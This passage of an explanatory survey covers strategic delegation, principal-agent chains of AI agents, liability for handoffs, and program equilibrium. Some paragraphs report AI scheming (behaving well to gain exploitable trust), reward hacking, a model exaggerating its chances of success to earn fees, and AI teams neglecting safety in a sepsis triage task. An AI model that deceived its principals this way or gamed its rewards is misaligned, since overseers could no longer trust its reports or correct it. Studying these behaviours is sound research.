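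Koçkesen and Ok think the proposer should believe that the responder's agent has a tough contract. A responder who pays for a weak agent ends up with nothing, but she could have had $1 by playing herself, so she would hire an agent only if she had given it a tough contract. Game theorists call this kind of reasoning, from a costly choice to its likely purpose, forward induction. Koçkesen and Ok prove that a version of it makes delegation worthwhile in a wide class of games, provided that hiring is cheap enough, only one side can delegate and nobody can renegotiate the contract once play begins. Hiring a free agent gives the proposer no such evidence, because a responder whose free agent is weak still gets $1.

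People may not reason this way. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders who used a delegate with a hidden contract received a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. Proposers who used delegates received more, although they weren't using the delegates to commit to anything.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) identifies other conditions that matter, including whether the game may be repeated and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. It also matters whether the principal rewards the agent according to results or tells it exactly which strategy to follow. AI agents can receive either kind of mandate.

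### Contracts that can be rewritten

A public contract may not commit anyone if the principal and agent can change it later. Suppose the proposer makes a low offer to a tough agent. Refusing leaves the responder and her agent with nothing, while accepting gives them $1 to share. They both gain by dropping the contract, and the proposer knows it. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain that if renegotiation is free and contracts can cover every outcome, delegation leads to the same result as backward induction in the game without delegation.

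The contract may survive renegotiation if the principal cannot see what the other side has done. Suppose the agent earns 1 by accepting a low offer and 2 by accepting a high one, and owes the principal 2 if it accepts and 0.5 if it refuses. After a low offer, the agent loses 1 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. After a high offer, it breaks even by accepting and loses 0.5 by refusing, so it accepts. An agent with a low offer would like to renegotiate, but an agent with a high offer would also like to pay less. Since the principal can't tell them apart, she can reasonably refuse both, and the threat to reject low offers remains credible.

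This protection doesn't work in every game. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right, and then player 2's agent chooses left or right. If both choose left, the players get 2 and 1. If both choose right, they get 1 and 2, and otherwise they get nothing. Player 2 would like to commit her agent to choosing right whatever player 1 does. To extract the full value of 2, she has to charge the agent 2 for choosing right, and she must charge at least 3 for left to stop it from choosing left when player 1 does. If player 1 chooses left anyway, the agent can offer to pay her 2.5 whatever it does. She cannot see player 1's move, but she gains by accepting because she expected only 2. The agent then chooses left and loses 1.5 instead of 2. Player 1 can foresee this, so the commitment fails.

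The timing of renegotiation also matters. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers a Cournot duopoly in which owners can renegotiate only before the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can use them to reach any profits at least as high as those of ordinary delegation, including the highest joint profit. With the numbers above, each firm's profit would rise from 2/25 to as much as 1/8, and customers would pay higher prices.

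### AI mandates as contracts

An AI agent's mandate is unusually easy to rewrite. A human agent has to agree to a new contract, but a principal can usually edit a language model's written instructions, or prompt, without anyone's consent. The principal can often read the agent's conversations too. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's bargaining game, the principal lacked such information, and this protected the contract from being rewritten. To make a commitment credible, a principal may have to give up both the ability to change the prompt and access to the conversation.

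One technical aid is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of exactly what software is running. The statement can cover the model and its prompt. The table compares attestation with weaker arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the other side can verify | Can the principal change the mandate during play? | Is it a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public model name, private prompt** | At most which model is in use | Yes | Only to behaviour that no prompt can change |
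| **Published prompt without proof** | Nothing about the prompt actually in use | Yes | No |
| **Attested model and prompt, still editable** | What was running when the hardware signed | Yes | Only until the next edit |
| **Attested model and prompt, locked until play ends** | What is running throughout | No | Yes, if the other side can predict what the agent will do |

If the other side knows only the name of the agent's model, the case is closest to the one that Koçkesen and Ok study, in which the other side knows that an agent is present but not what its principal has told it. Forward induction is unlikely to help if the model is cheap or comes free with a phone. The name can still be informative if, for example, the developer has trained the model never to make false threats and no prompt can undo this. As with Katz's contract terms, the restriction exists for another reason and commits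 the agent as a side effect. The commitment lasts only while the principal keeps using that model.

A mandate amounts to an observable, lasting contract only if it is locked and attested. The lock must also prevent the principal from overruling or replacing the agent. These conditions apply to every part of a mandate, including how patient the agent is when it bargains.

### Misreporting to a learning agent

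Learning agents can make a hidden mandate effective. In Kolumbus and Nisan's Cournot example, the rival's agent never sees a firm's reported cost, but it sees the firm's output each round and adjusts to it. The firm doesn't have to prove what it reported, as long as it leaves the report unchanged for long enough. If the firm raised its reported cost after the rival's agent had cut back, it would earn more for a while, but the rival's agent would then learn to produce more again.

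In Kolumbus and Nisan's game where misreporting can benefit both users, one user has a dominant strategy and still gains by misleading their own agent. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is dominant for the row player, and the column player's best response is left, so truthful reports give the row player 2. If the row player could commit to top, the column player would choose right and the row player would get 3. The row player can't commit directly, but it can tell its agent that top and left is worth 5 instead of 1. The row player's agent then learns to play top half the time, and the column player's agent learns to play left a quarter of the time, which gives the row player an average of 3. Reporting an even higher number brings its average close to 3.5. The column player can respond by reporting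 its payoff from top and left as just under 4. The agents then almost always play top and right.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy has a reason to misreport its payoffs whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium, provided it can alter enough of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two are the same. A truthfully instructed rival defects whatever the other agent does, so a user only loses by making its own agent more cooperative.

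In Cournot games, total output is never lower in the equilibrium of the users' reports than under truthful reporting. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both were truthful. But a firm with much lower costs may be able to earn more by driving its rival out. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and the cost per unit is 0.3 for firm 1 and 0.6 for firm 2. With truthful reports, firm 2 produces a little and firm 1 earns 0.111. If firm 1 reports a cost of 0.2, its agent produces 0.4 and the price falls to 0.6, which is firm 2's cost, so firm 2 cannot profit by producing. Firm 1 then earns 0.12. Truthful reports are an equilibrium only if one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both firms' costs are zero and they cannot report lower ones.

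The effects of misreporting can also cancel out. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, truthful reports give the players 1/5 and 1/3. The first can raise its payoff to 1/3 by misreporting while the second is truthful, and the second can raise its payoff to 2/5 by misreporting while the first is truthful. When their reports are in equilibrium, both misreport and again get 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-by-two game of this type. The rules of the game therefore determine whether misreporting helps the users, harms them or leaves their payoffs unchanged, as does the auction format when bidders use learning agents.

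### People who delegate to fixed programs

Delegation can also stop people from changing their minds. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this with groups of six in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Each person started with 40 tokens and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost them.

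When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups succeeded. In other groups, each person had to choose one of five simple programs to play all ten rounds, and 13 of 15 groups succeeded. When people set their program's rules, 7 of 8 groups succeeded. These numbers are small. In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with about 15 if they had succeeded at the same rate as the groups that played directly. Payoffs also varied more under delegation, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

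Participants did not see one another's programs before choosing their own, so this was not the kind of commitment Schelling described. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation helped by keeping people to their plans even when they felt betrayed.

A larger experiment found that this has a drawback. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied 115 groups of four, each with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything if they missed it. The programs could react to what others had contributed, but people couldn't revise them during the game. People who delegated contributed something in more rounds, but only 42 of their 71 groups reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly.

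Most of the difference came from games in which people could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4. In those games, 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded, compared with about half of those that delegated. When the only choices were 0, 2 and 4, delegating groups contributed more on average but were no more likely to succeed. Some overshot the target and others fell short, because nobody could correct course near the end. The smaller groups and lower risk may partly explain the difference from the earlier experiment.

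After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues unexpectedly announced a second one and let people reprogram their agents. People whose groups had failed generally programmed their agents to contribute more. Among groups that had played directly, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Being able to reprogram their agents between games therefore did not make people unwilling to cooperate, though they still could not reprogram them during a game.

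People can also use delegation to act worse than they otherwise would. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to choose the agents who gave away the least. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which delegating to AI made dishonesty more likely, and people preferred agents that would cheat without being explicitly told to.

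## Delegation chains: agents that hire agents

Agents can delegate too. A person might ask an AI agent to arrange a trip, and that agent might pass the hotel booking to a second agent, which uses a third to compare prices. An agent in the middle of the chain is also a principal to the agent below it. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that even AutoGPT, a rudimentary early agent, could create further agents to help with its tasks.

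Economists analyse delegation with principal-agent theory, which separates two kinds of ignorance. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means the principal cannot see what the agent does after taking the job, such as whether it checks its work. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the agent already knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as its own costs or ability. Many models also assume limited liability, under which the principal can withhold payment after a failure but cannot fine the agent.

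### What each extra tier costs

Suppose a worker's task succeeds with probability 0.9 if the worker makes an effort and 0.5 if it does not. The effort costs the worker 0.2. The principal sees only the final result, so it pays b for success and nothing for failure. The worker makes the effort if

0.9b − 0.2 ≥ 0.5b,

which requires b to be at least 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The principal then pays 0.45 on average for an effort that costs 0.2. The remaining 0.25 is a rent, a payment beyond what the agent needs to cover its costs. The worker can keep this rent because it could earn 0.25 on average without making any effort.

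Now suppose the principal hires a middle agent, which hires the worker. The middle agent does none of the work, and the principal cannot see what it offers the worker. It gets B if the task succeeds. If it promises the worker 0.5 for success, it expects to keep 0.9(B − 0.5). If it promises nothing, the worker makes no effort, but the middle agent still expects 0.5B. It therefore pays for effort only if

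0.9(B − 0.5) ≥ 0.5B,

which requires B to be at least 0.9 × 0.5/0.4 = 1.125. A second middle agent would face the same choice with 1.125 in place of 0.5, so the principal would have to pay about 2.53.

Each tier multiplies the payment by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. An agent that has to pass on x after a success expects to pay out 0.9x, but this raises its own chance of earning anything by only 0.4. In general, if success has probability p with effort and q without, effort costs c, and there are n middle agents, the principal must pay

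c/(p − q) × [p/(p − q)]ⁿ.

Better monitoring reduces this factor. Suppose an audit detects missing effort with probability m, and the principal pays nothing when it does, even if the task succeeds. The chance of earning the payment without effort falls from q to q(1 − m). The last column of the table shows the payments when m is 1/2, which lowers the factor to 0.9/0.65, or about 1.38.

| Middle agents | Payment for success | Average total payment | Payment for success with audits |
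|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| **One** | 1.125 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| **Two** | 2.53 | 2.28 | 0.59 |

If the audit always detects missing effort, the factor is 1 and extra tiers add nothing to the payment. The same is true if the principal can see and dictate what the middle agent pays the worker.

Without monitoring, a principal may choose not to pay for effort. If success is worth 2 to the principal, it expects 1.35 by hiring the worker directly and paying for effort, but only 0.79 by paying for effort through a middle agent. Paying nothing and accepting a 50% chance of success is worth 1, which is better than paying through the middle agent. The worker then makes no effort, although effort would cost 0.2 and add 0.8 to the expected value of the result.

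These rents depend on limited liability. If the middle agent could pay in advance, the principal could sell it the contract for 0.5625, which is what the middle agent expects to keep, and the principal's average cost would fall back to 0.45. Contracting through an agent can improve incentives if that agent also does some of the work. In *Hierarchic contracting*, an agent who hires her teammates has an extra reason to work hard, because her effort raises their expected wages and so makes them more willing to accept her terms.

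### When a chain costs nothing extra

Hidden information can also raise the price of using a middle agent. Suppose a supplier's cost is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. A principal who needs the goods every time can buy directly by offering 3. A middle agent who is paid R on delivery could also offer the supplier 3 and keep R − 3. Or it could offer 1, which the supplier accepts half the time, for an expected profit of (R − 1)/2. It offers 3 only if R is at least 5, so the principal has to pay at least 5 through the agent, instead of 3 directly, to get the goods every time.

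The principal can avoid this extra cost if it can fine the middle agent 2 for failing to deliver. A payment of 3 is then enough, because the middle agent expects no gain from offering the supplier 1 instead of 3. It earns nothing if it offers 3, and if it offers 1 it is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 2, which averages to zero.

*Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) gives general conditions under which a principal loses nothing by delegating contracting. The principal must be able to monitor each agent's contribution to joint production well enough, and the parties must sign their contracts in a particular order. These conditions are generally necessary as well as sufficient. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006) describes the order as top-down contracting and adds that the agents must be risk neutral,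 meaning they care only about their average payoff.

Under top-down contracting, the middle agent commits to the principal before it deals with the worker. Otherwise it could learn the worker's costs first and turn down the principal's contract whenever those costs were high. A middle agent that also produces something is tempted to buy too little from the worker, because it treats the worker's profit margin as a cost. The principal can correct this only if it can monitor who produced what.

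In these models a chain can at best equal direct contracting, because the principal could reproduce the outcome of any chain by asking every agent for its information and telling each one what to do. This result, known as the revelation principle, assumes that communication and calculation take no time or effort, that agents do not collude and that the principal can commit to its rules. Principals often delegate because they can't process everything themselves, so a chain that matches direct contracting in theory may work better in practice.

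Tirole (1985) studies collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which became a journal article in 1986. His model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner sees only that the worker has delivered some goods, while the supervisor checks a sample for faults. If the owner can observe every payment, a fixed wage gives the supervisor no reason to lie, so the owner can use the supervisor's reports to set the worker's pay.

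This fails if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. If a bad report would cost the worker $100, the worker would pay up to $100 to prevent it. The two do best by choosing the report that brings them the largest total payment and sharing the gain. In this example the supervisor becomes useless, so the owner would not hire one. Tirole thinks the reward usually isn't money. He argues that long relationships make such favours easier to enforce, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts.

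Tirole's example is extreme because the owner never learns anything about quality. If she learned something about it, she could make the supervisor's pay depend on it. A risk-neutral supervisor could also pay the owner a fixed sum and keep the profits, which would give it a full incentive to make the worker perform well. But a supervisor with limited liability cannot promise a fixed sum, because it could not pay after a failure.

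Whether the supervisor can forge evidence also matters. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, uses a similar three-tier model to show that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. Activity logs that a supervising AI agent could withhold but not alter would meet this condition.

### Restricting what a middle agent can offer

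A principal who can't deal with the worker or supplier directly may still limit the terms that the middle agent offers. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, work out what such limits can achieve. In their model, the principal specifies which menus of contracts are allowed. The middle agent, which has private information, picks one, and the worker or supplier chooses a contract from it or walks away.

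They prove that the principal can reach an outcome if and only if it meets two conditions. The middle agent must be willing to take part and reveal its information truthfully, given what it expects the other party to know. The other party must be willing to do the same even after learning the middle agent's information. The second condition is stricter because the choice of menu can reveal that information.

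For example, suppose a company's purchasing division has a high or low need for some goods, with equal probability, and a supplier can make them for 5. If the company dealt with both directly, it could pay the supplier 8 when the need is high and 4 when it is low. The supplier would agree in advance, since the average price is 6. But if the division makes the offer, the supplier sees the price before accepting, so it refuses 4.

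The loss from this restriction depends on the problem. Suppose two partners each own half of a business. Each values the whole business at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. One partner names a price for the whole, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell a half share at half that price. A partner who values the business at 0.8 does best by naming 0.65, because she will probably be the buyer. If the other partner values it at 0.7, he buys her half even though the business is worth more to her.

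Thereze and Vaidya prove that no restriction on the menus can make such a division always efficient without a subsidy, however the partners split ownership. A central mechanism can do so if the partners' shares are similar enough. If neither party owns the asset at the start, delegation loses nothing.

In other cases, simple limits work well. An organisation whose purchasing division likes to overspend should cap the division's expected spending and let it offer any terms within that cap. A manufacturer that sells through a retailer can tie the resale price to the wholesale price and offer to buy back unsold goods. It can then earn as much as it would from the best auction between the retailer and the customer.

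Thereze and Vaidya assume that the principal can observe and enforce the terms offered further down the chain, so they avoid Tirole's problem of secret deals. The principal has less control in *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025), setting only the middle agent's reward. The middle agent then designs the rules for agents with private costs.

### Whose wages?

Economists developed these results for people and firms, and researchers disagree about how well they fit AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the theory applies whenever one AI agent supervises others. The supervisor can't see everything its subagents have read or done, partly because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The subagents' aims may also differ from the supervisor's.

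Rauba and colleagues apply the theory to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its principal did not give it. A system that is already acting on those aims is taking hidden actions, while one that behaves well only to gain trust it can exploit later is hiding information about what kind of agent it is. They argue that a supervisor that could check all the work without effort or expense would have little reason to delegate, and so they reject the objection that better technology will let supervisors observe everything.

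Kolt also uses principal-agent theory to identify problems with AI agents, but doubts that the theory's usual remedies will work. Bonuses and fines motivate people because people care about money, whereas an AI agent pursues whatever its developers trained or programmed it to pursue. Developers could make it care about its own income, but this would create the conflict of interest that a contract is supposed to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which bonuses can't fix. Monitoring is also expensive when agents work very quickly and at large scale, and AI monitors may have the same faults as the agents they watch.

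Another difference, according to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), is that an AI agent's memory and skills may change after the principal delegates a task to it, so what the principal knew about the agent at the start may no longer be true.

Whether the chain calculation applies depends on who bears the costs. If different firms operate the agents, the firms earn the fees and pay for the computing. Effort might mean using a better model that costs 0.2 more per task and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. If a firm refunds its fee after a failure but pays no damages, it has limited liability, and the factor of 2.25 applies even if none of the AI systems responds to financial incentives. If one firm runs the whole chain, payments between its agents stay within the firm, so it loses no rent to them.

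Training rewards are also something like wages, but a developer can raise or lower them for free and can make them negative, so limited liability does not apply and the developer pays no rent. Hidden action is still a problem, because a system may learn to get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Language models can also respond to incentives that a prompt merely describes. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a model exaggerated its chances of success to earn fees that existed only in the game.

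A principal can also limit what an agent can do, which works whether or not the agent responds to rewards. Fudenberg and Liang consider fixing the share of patients an AI can treat, as well as limiting its information. If the doctor in the earlier example lets an AI choose which 20% of patients to treat, the result per patient in the population must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The doctor can enforce the limit just by counting the treatments.

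### Liability and the number of handoffs

Fines and damages can still influence the people and firms behind AI agents. Kolt explains that under common law an agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. It is less clear how this rule applies to AI agents, or whether a subagent should report to the agent that appointed it or to the human at the top of the chain.

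The length of the chain may also change what the human is liable for. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a person who chooses an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses other agents, a claim against the person is more likely to be for negligent supervision.

In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, Hoshino models liability for handoffs between agents as a game. Each handoff can lose context, make the work harder to audit and obscure who is responsible for the result. A regulator first chooses what share of the harm from handoffs developers must pay for, and the developers then decide where to divide a sequence of tasks between agents. Hoshino proves that developers who bear less than the full cost of these harms divide the work among too many agents.

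Suppose, for example, that k handoffs are worth 12√k to the developers because they allow more specialised agents, and that each handoff causes harm of 2. The best number of handoffs is 9, which gives a net benefit of 36 − 18 = 18. If developers pay for three quarters of the harm, each handoff costs them 1.5, so they choose 16 and the net benefit falls to 48 − 32 = 16. If they pay for half the harm, they choose 36, and the net benefit falls to 72 − 72 = 0.

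In this example, the fraction of the benefit lost depends only on the share of harm that developers pay for. Hoshino obtains a similar result, with a formula for the loss that doesn't depend on the size of the workflow, the productivity of the agents or the scale of handoff costs. Full liability would remove the excess handoffs, but enforcing it is expensive, so the regulator must weigh the cost of enforcement against the loss from excess handoffs. Under the best policy, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would reduce the loss to about a quarter.

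Engineers can also try to make each handoff safer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which delegating a task also means assigning authority and responsibility for it. Agents would bid for tasks under contracts that specify how to verify the result and what penalty follows a breach. A delegating agent would monitor progress and could replace an agent that performed badly. Agents could skip these steps for small, routine tasks, where the overhead might outweigh the task's value.

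Their main safety rule is *contract-first decomposition*. An agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, it should keep dividing the task until it can verify each part. In the earlier wage example, better verification reduces the factor by which each tier raises the payment. But dividing a task creates more handoffs, and checking every part does not show that the parts work safely together.

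Tomašev and colleagues also worry about the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent follows without question. Suppose one agent slightly misunderstands a request and passes it to a second, which passes it to a third. If the instruction breaks no explicit rule, each agent may carry it out and add to the error. The researchers suggest training agents to recognise ambiguous requests and question them or ask a human. They have not tested the full framework, and an agent that asked too often would remove much of the benefit of delegation.

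### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

AI agents can also fail as a team even when they share a goal and nobody pays them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams could do better work than a single agent while giving less attention to ethics and safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later used five of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate why.

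In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

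In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

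More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from how the team performs on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents do less to prevent harm because others might prevent it. Agents in teams tested the complete program and noticed its failures less often than single agents did. They were also less likely to fix the failures they noticed, since these might lie outside their assigned part. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and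 fixing, the difference was only 4 points.

This is evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the whole gap. A language model with access to each program's results classified the behaviours from transcripts. Srinivasan and colleagues told it to quote evidence for every judgement, but the results could still have influenced its judgements. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

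The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for its safety, with authority to change any part of the code. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. Putting one coder in charge of safety helped mainly by restoring testing and repair, while the specification seems to have made the coders more cautious. Group chats and reviews of each coder's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

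The same approach worked when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Srinivasan and colleagues gave authority over the team to an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model with a clear gap on this task, adding only the ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent.

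## Programs that read each other before they act

A locked and attested mandate lets the other side see how an agent will behave. If both agents have such mandates, each mandate can also make its agent's action depend on the other mandate's text. Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The program takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs an action or a probability for each action. In the terms used earlier, the principals choose programs in the agent-choice game, and the programs then play the delegation game.

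In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The model relies on a program being both a set of instructions to carry out and a file that another program can read, a property that John von Neumann described in the 1940s.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later researchers call it CliqueBot. If both principals submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each principal gets a payoff of 2.

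If one principal submits any other program, CliqueBot finds that the texts differ and defects. The principal who switched then gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot only compares two files and never runs the other program, so the two programs can't end up waiting for each other forever.

Defecting is still the better action against any fixed action of the other player. But a principal can no longer switch to defection while the other side keeps cooperating, because changing its program also changes the text the other program reads. Two CliqueBots always cooperate, which also improves on the earlier example, where agents rewarded for matching each other could match by both defecting.

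### The folk theorem for programs

The same method works in other games. Tennenholtz starts with a target, which is a strategy for each player, possibly a randomised one. The target must give each player at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to if they tried. In a two-player game, this is the player's security level. (With three or more players it can be higher, because punishers who randomise independently cannot always push a player down to its security level.)

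All players then submit the same program, which contains the target and a punishment for each player. It follows two rules:

1. If another player's program differs from this one, play this player's part in punishing that player.
2. If all the programs are identical, play this player's part in the target.

If everyone submits this program, they reach the target outcome. A player who submits a different one is punished and gets no more than it would have got from the target. In a two-player game, no player can get less than its security level in equilibrium, because it could always submit a program that ignores the other's text and plays safe. The program equilibrium payoffs are therefore exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least its security level. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

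In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the row player cooperates with probability x and the column player with probability y. Their expected payoffs are 3y − x and 3x − y, and both security levels are 0. Any x and y that give both players at least 0 can be an equilibrium. These include mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and an outcome in which the row player always cooperates and the column player cooperates a third of the time, which gives them 0 and about 2.67.

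The theory permits almost any outcome and so predicts very little, which is a serious objection to it. This permissiveness is also a practical problem. If each principal submits a program built around its own preferred target, the texts differ and both programs carry out their punishments, which is one way commitments can conflict.

Tennenholtz's players also have to randomise separately, which limits the payoffs they can reach. In the earlier game, the players get 2 and 1 if both choose left, 1 and 2 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If a shared coin toss decided between left and right, each player would get 1.5 on average. When they randomise separately, they sometimes fail to match, and the highest equal payoffs they can reach are 0.75 each on average.

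*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from programs to conditional commitments in general. Such commitments can be circular. If two people each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems with simple commitment devices. For any two-player game, they construct a single commitment game whose equilibria can produce every feasible pair of payoffs at or above the players' security levels. The commitments are also voluntary, because each player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

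### Why exact matching is fragile

Two firms might write versions of CliqueBot that differ only in the name of a variable. The versions would behave identically, but each would find a difference in the text and defect, so both firms would get 0. The firms would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and either could end cooperation by fixing a harmless bug. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) therefore considers this equilibrium unlikely in practice.

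In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) set two requirements for a better program. It should be robust, meaning that it can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, and unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. CliqueBot meets only the second requirement.

### Cooperating after a proof

One fix is to search for a proof instead of comparing texts. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every formal proof of up to k symbols. It cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

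DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because a sound proof system can't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, DupocBot finds a short proof of cooperation and cooperates if k is large enough.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the two cooperate, as Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows. This outcome is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

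Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If P had a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. This follows from the code, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this can also prove P. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then P is true".

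1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of P.
2. So if L is provable, P is provable. The system already knows that if P is provable, P is true. Therefore, if L is provable, P is true.
3. That conclusion is L, and the system has just proved it. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

Ordinary logic puts no limit on the length of these proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) credits Andrew Critch with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell used it in 2022 to show that two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough. The pair is then a program equilibrium, because an opponent could earn more than 2 only by defecting while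 DupocBot cooperates, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

However, DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, another program from this literature, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot before it cooperates. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

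### Cooperating after a simulation

Oesterheld proposed a simpler fix that needs no formal logic. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

If two copies of this program meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. But each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain will end. With ε = 0.05, its average length is 20 programs. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy its move, so both players always cooperate.

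Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent gets 3 times this probability, minus p for its own cooperation, which comes to

3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's average payoff rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating and getting 2. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets only 0.15 on average. Oesterheld's program loses an average of 0.05 against such an opponent, so it is slightly exploitable, unlike DupocBot.

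Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulation takes the place of the previous round. The comparison depends on the opponent behaving in the simulation as it would in the real game. An opponent that could tell the two apart could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and earn close to 3.

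Principals would gain little if programs that use proofs could not cooperate with programs that use simulations. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two kinds of program cooperate and that the pair is an equilibrium. If DupocBot cooperates, the simulating program certainly does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. The proof system can establish this, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

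### Simulation with more than two players

If three players use Oesterheld's program and each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. This is 1.9 when ε is 0.05, so the simulations can multiply without end.

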